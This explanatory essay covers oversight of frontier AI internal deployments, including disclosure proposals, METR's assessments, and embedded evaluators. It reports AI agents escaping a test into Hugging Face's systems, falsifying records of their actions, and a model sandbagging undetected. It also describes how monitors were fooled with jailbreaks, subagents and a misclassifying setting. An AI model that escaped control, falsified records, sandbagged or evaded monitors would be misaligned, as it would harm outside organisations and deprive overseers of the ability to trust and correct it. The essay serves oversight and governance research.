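The state laws do not specify what a summary of internal-use risk should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a workshop paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes 15 questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

A company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they are much more capable, for example at hacking. It would also report their scores on tests of AI research skills and the share of its internal AI computation that goes to them. Outsiders could then estimate how dangerous the models are and how fast the company is automating its research. But rivals might also learn about an unannounced training run, or see computing power move to internal research and feel pressure to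 do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first, publishing after a short delay, and giving rough proportions instead of exact figures. Anthropic has already published one such number, a fourfold average productivity gain that its staff reported from using Mythos Preview.

The questions on usage cover the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers show how far a mistake could spread. If nobody checks the code a model writes for training its successor, a flaw could pass into the successor. But the answers may reveal valuable working methods or embarrass a company that leaves its models largely unsupervised. Companies can protect their methods by giving general summaries. Charnock and colleagues admit that nothing fully removes the risk of embarrassment, but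 argue that a company benefits from finding such problems early.

A company would list its monitoring and other safety controls, describe how it has tried to defeat them, and report how its models score on tests for misalignment. This would give outsiders some evidence that the controls work and let experts look for weaknesses, but it could also help attackers find those weaknesses. Describing the classifiers that monitor a model is much riskier than describing how the company trains it to behave well.

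Reporting on governance covers which uses the company forbids, who has access, how staff can report problems, what worrying behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond, and how often it reviews its rules. Knowing how many people have access, and how senior they are, helps outsiders judge the risk of insider misuse and of a few people controlling a powerful system. But a company that must publish its failings may stop looking for them, and a company may excuse its own rules by pointing to a rival with weaker ones.

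If 15 answers are too many, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four: the behaviour a company monitors and its planned responses, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The last item seems especially useful because regulators can track it from one report to the next, and a fall would show that people were checking less of the work that shapes future models.

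### Rivals and attackers

The main objection to these reporting requirements is that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. The worry is well founded for information about safeguards. Someone who knows which monitoring tools a company uses, and what those tools missed in testing, knows where to start an attack. A misaligned model that came across the report could use it in the same way.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors in confidence, as other industries do in audits. This is a good answer for safeguards and research plans. It keeps the details from attackers, and rivals have no reason to speed up in response to computing figures they never see. All three states already accept the principle by exempting the internal-use summaries from their public records laws.

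Confidential reporting carries its own security risk, because an office that held detailed accounts of several companies' defences would attract hackers. Brief summaries reduce that risk but give officials less information. Reports are also of little use if the people who read them can't act on them. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints, but not the summaries.

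Secrecy also makes a misleading report harder to expose. Charnock and colleagues think companies have weak incentives to mislead, because their public frameworks are a written record that regulators can later hold against them. All three states also penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But someone must first discover that a statement is false, and an official who has only the company's own summary has little to check it against.

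## How outsiders check internal use

Researchers whom the companies invited in have come closest of any outsiders to checking the companies' own accounts. METR has done much of this work. In 2026 its staff assessed four companies together, helped investigate an incident at OpenAI, and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much AI speeds up research there.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* tested a review procedure as well as presenting findings. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR could test the strongest models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the raw reasoning that these models write before they answer. The four companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote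 the public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose.

Because METR assessed the companies rather than a particular release, it can repeat the assessment periodically, even when no launch is near, and cover models that never reach customers.

METR mainly asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own without anyone at the company knowing or approving. It grouped the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of potential rogue deployments to increase substantially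 within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information. Each could also redact or anonymise its own information, and METR disclosed these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

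METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is more useful for judging the industry than for identifying the most careless company.

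### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

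METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

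The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and messier research may not have accelerated as much.

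Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The report quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern has some merit, since publishing methods that speed up research could also help careless rivals. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and outside experts can't test METR's interpretation.

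The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

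The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D automation is a doubling of progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the review prompted the announcement, but without METR the public would not have known how close the private estimate was to the threshold.

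### The July 2026 incident

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI agents driven mainly by an internal-only research model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet use. A related security problem followed in July, but nobody connected the two in time to prevent the break-in, which happened about six weeks after the first warning.

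An outside official reading OpenAI's figures might not have seen the danger either, because a small gap in monitoring can include the most dangerous work. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the incident took place.

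After the incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, and their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could redact information, but the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the report.

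OpenAI also defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July, according to a summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). The full report covers a longer period, but that too begins about a month after the first warning. The researchers studied how the agents behaved, so their report does not independently explain why OpenAI's managers failed to connect the warnings.

The work was also too large for three people. They had planned to spend two days on site, but faced about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and were often unreliable. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the agents had used techniques that falsified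 the record of their actions.

An opinion article from Transformer, excerpted in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The word is strong, but OpenAI controlled the access, period and redactions for an inquiry into its own failure.

The problem also occurred outside OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which internal models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A similar case at Meta became public in August.

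### Embedded assessments

Testing a finished model shortly before release would have missed the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons to look inside companies. Many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

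In September 2026, GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, published a detailed proposal for embedded assessments. In these assessments, independent evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. They usually work in the company's offices. Charnock, who led the proposal for 15 disclosure questions, also contributed to this one, which divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

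| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any part of the company's safety work | At least agent monitoring, security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with reasons from the company if it refuses a request |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
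| When do they work? | When the company chooses, periodically, after certain events or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms that both sides agree in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights for the company |
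| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body or the government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government if they fail to act |

A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why the proposal starts with monitoring. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's systems for monitoring internal agents. Those systems missed subagents, which an agent launches to do part of its work, and any traffic outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting could also make the systems misclassify an agent's traffic, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

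Monitors that see an agent's actions can still misjudge them. The METR employee reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors with basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), even after warning the monitors about the attack. In other METR tests, reading the agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour caught from 52% to 80%. But OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this. Evaluators would also check whether alerts reach someone who can act before the harm is done, which the March trial did not test.

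The second area covers what stops an agent when monitoring fails. Evaluators would test whether agents can leave their test environments, reach model weights, or obtain the computing power and passwords they would need to operate unnoticed. They would also test the models' alignment throughout development and judge whether current methods are likely to work on stronger models.

Charnock and colleagues want outside review to be continuous because companies keep changing their models, tools and monitors. METR's March findings, for example, could become outdated soon after Anthropic altered its systems. Where continuous review isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews for now.

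### What the chief executives promised

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both committed in September to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, whether or not other companies followed. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which doesn't commit their companies to opening their systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also links to a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

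By 15 October, Anthropic had started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Lorica reports that, despite this employee-like access, METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models in the assessment they finished two weeks later.

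OpenAI announced its first four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal use.

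The fourth partner, the non-profit research lab Transluce, agreed to review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce's staff can examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model while the public report covers only released models.

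Critics say the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four partners seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees from reporting problems that managers have missed.

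Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge towards a weaker one in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

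### Secrecy and goodwill

Companies have real reasons to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator with broad access may learn about research plans or security weaknesses, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. Evaluators' notes can also end up in court, as happened to a consultant's report on a data breach at the US bank Capital One.

Other industries have found ways to manage these risks. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures, including company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs freely. Working on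 site also avoids one risk of remote testing, because the company doesn't have to send passwords for sensitive systems over the internet.

These measures justify controlling how evaluators handle information, but not letting a company choose which findings become public. GovAI's proposal would let companies redact sensitive details but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains a similar rule. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is much broader because it applies whatever the results contain.

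Evaluators can refuse payment, but it is harder for them to avoid depending on a company's goodwill, because an evaluator who offends the company may not be invited back. METR has acknowledged that this risk affected its work. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to rely on the most accommodating evaluator. It also wants evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company.

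GovAI's proposal suggests that exit clauses could reassure companies worried about their reputations by letting them withdraw before evaluators publish. This is close to the silent exit that METR identified as a weakness of its own pilot. An exit clause would do less harm if the evaluator could at least announce that the company had used it.

### Voluntary and compulsory access

Voluntary access has produced useful results quickly. An Anthropic employee proposed the March trial, and METR found flaws that no existing law would have required an outsider to look for. Cooperating companies can also let evaluators adjust their questions as they learn more, whereas an inspection required by law might follow a fixed list.

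But under a voluntary system, companies that admit outside evaluators risk embarrassment and lawsuits, and a company can avoid these risks by refusing all evaluators. This is why Stein-Perlman doubted in 2024 that external auditing would achieve much if only one company did it. Compulsory access would expose all large developers to the same risks and prevent them from withdrawing when the findings became uncomfortable. It would also let evaluators criticize a company bluntly without losing future access.

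Among the three US state laws, Illinois's yearly compliance audits come closest to outside inspection, but yearly audits are infrequent for systems that change every few weeks. Inspectors of US nuclear plants and banks have a legal right of access, and a similar right for AI evaluators could be combined with secrecy rules. A regulator could then read the evidence that Anthropic redacted without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

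A right of entry would not guarantee a good assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The highest level requires people who can find what a company has left out of its records. Few organisations have such people, and one of them, METR, is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the law required continuous assessments at every large developer next year, there would probably be too few qualified evaluators to do them.
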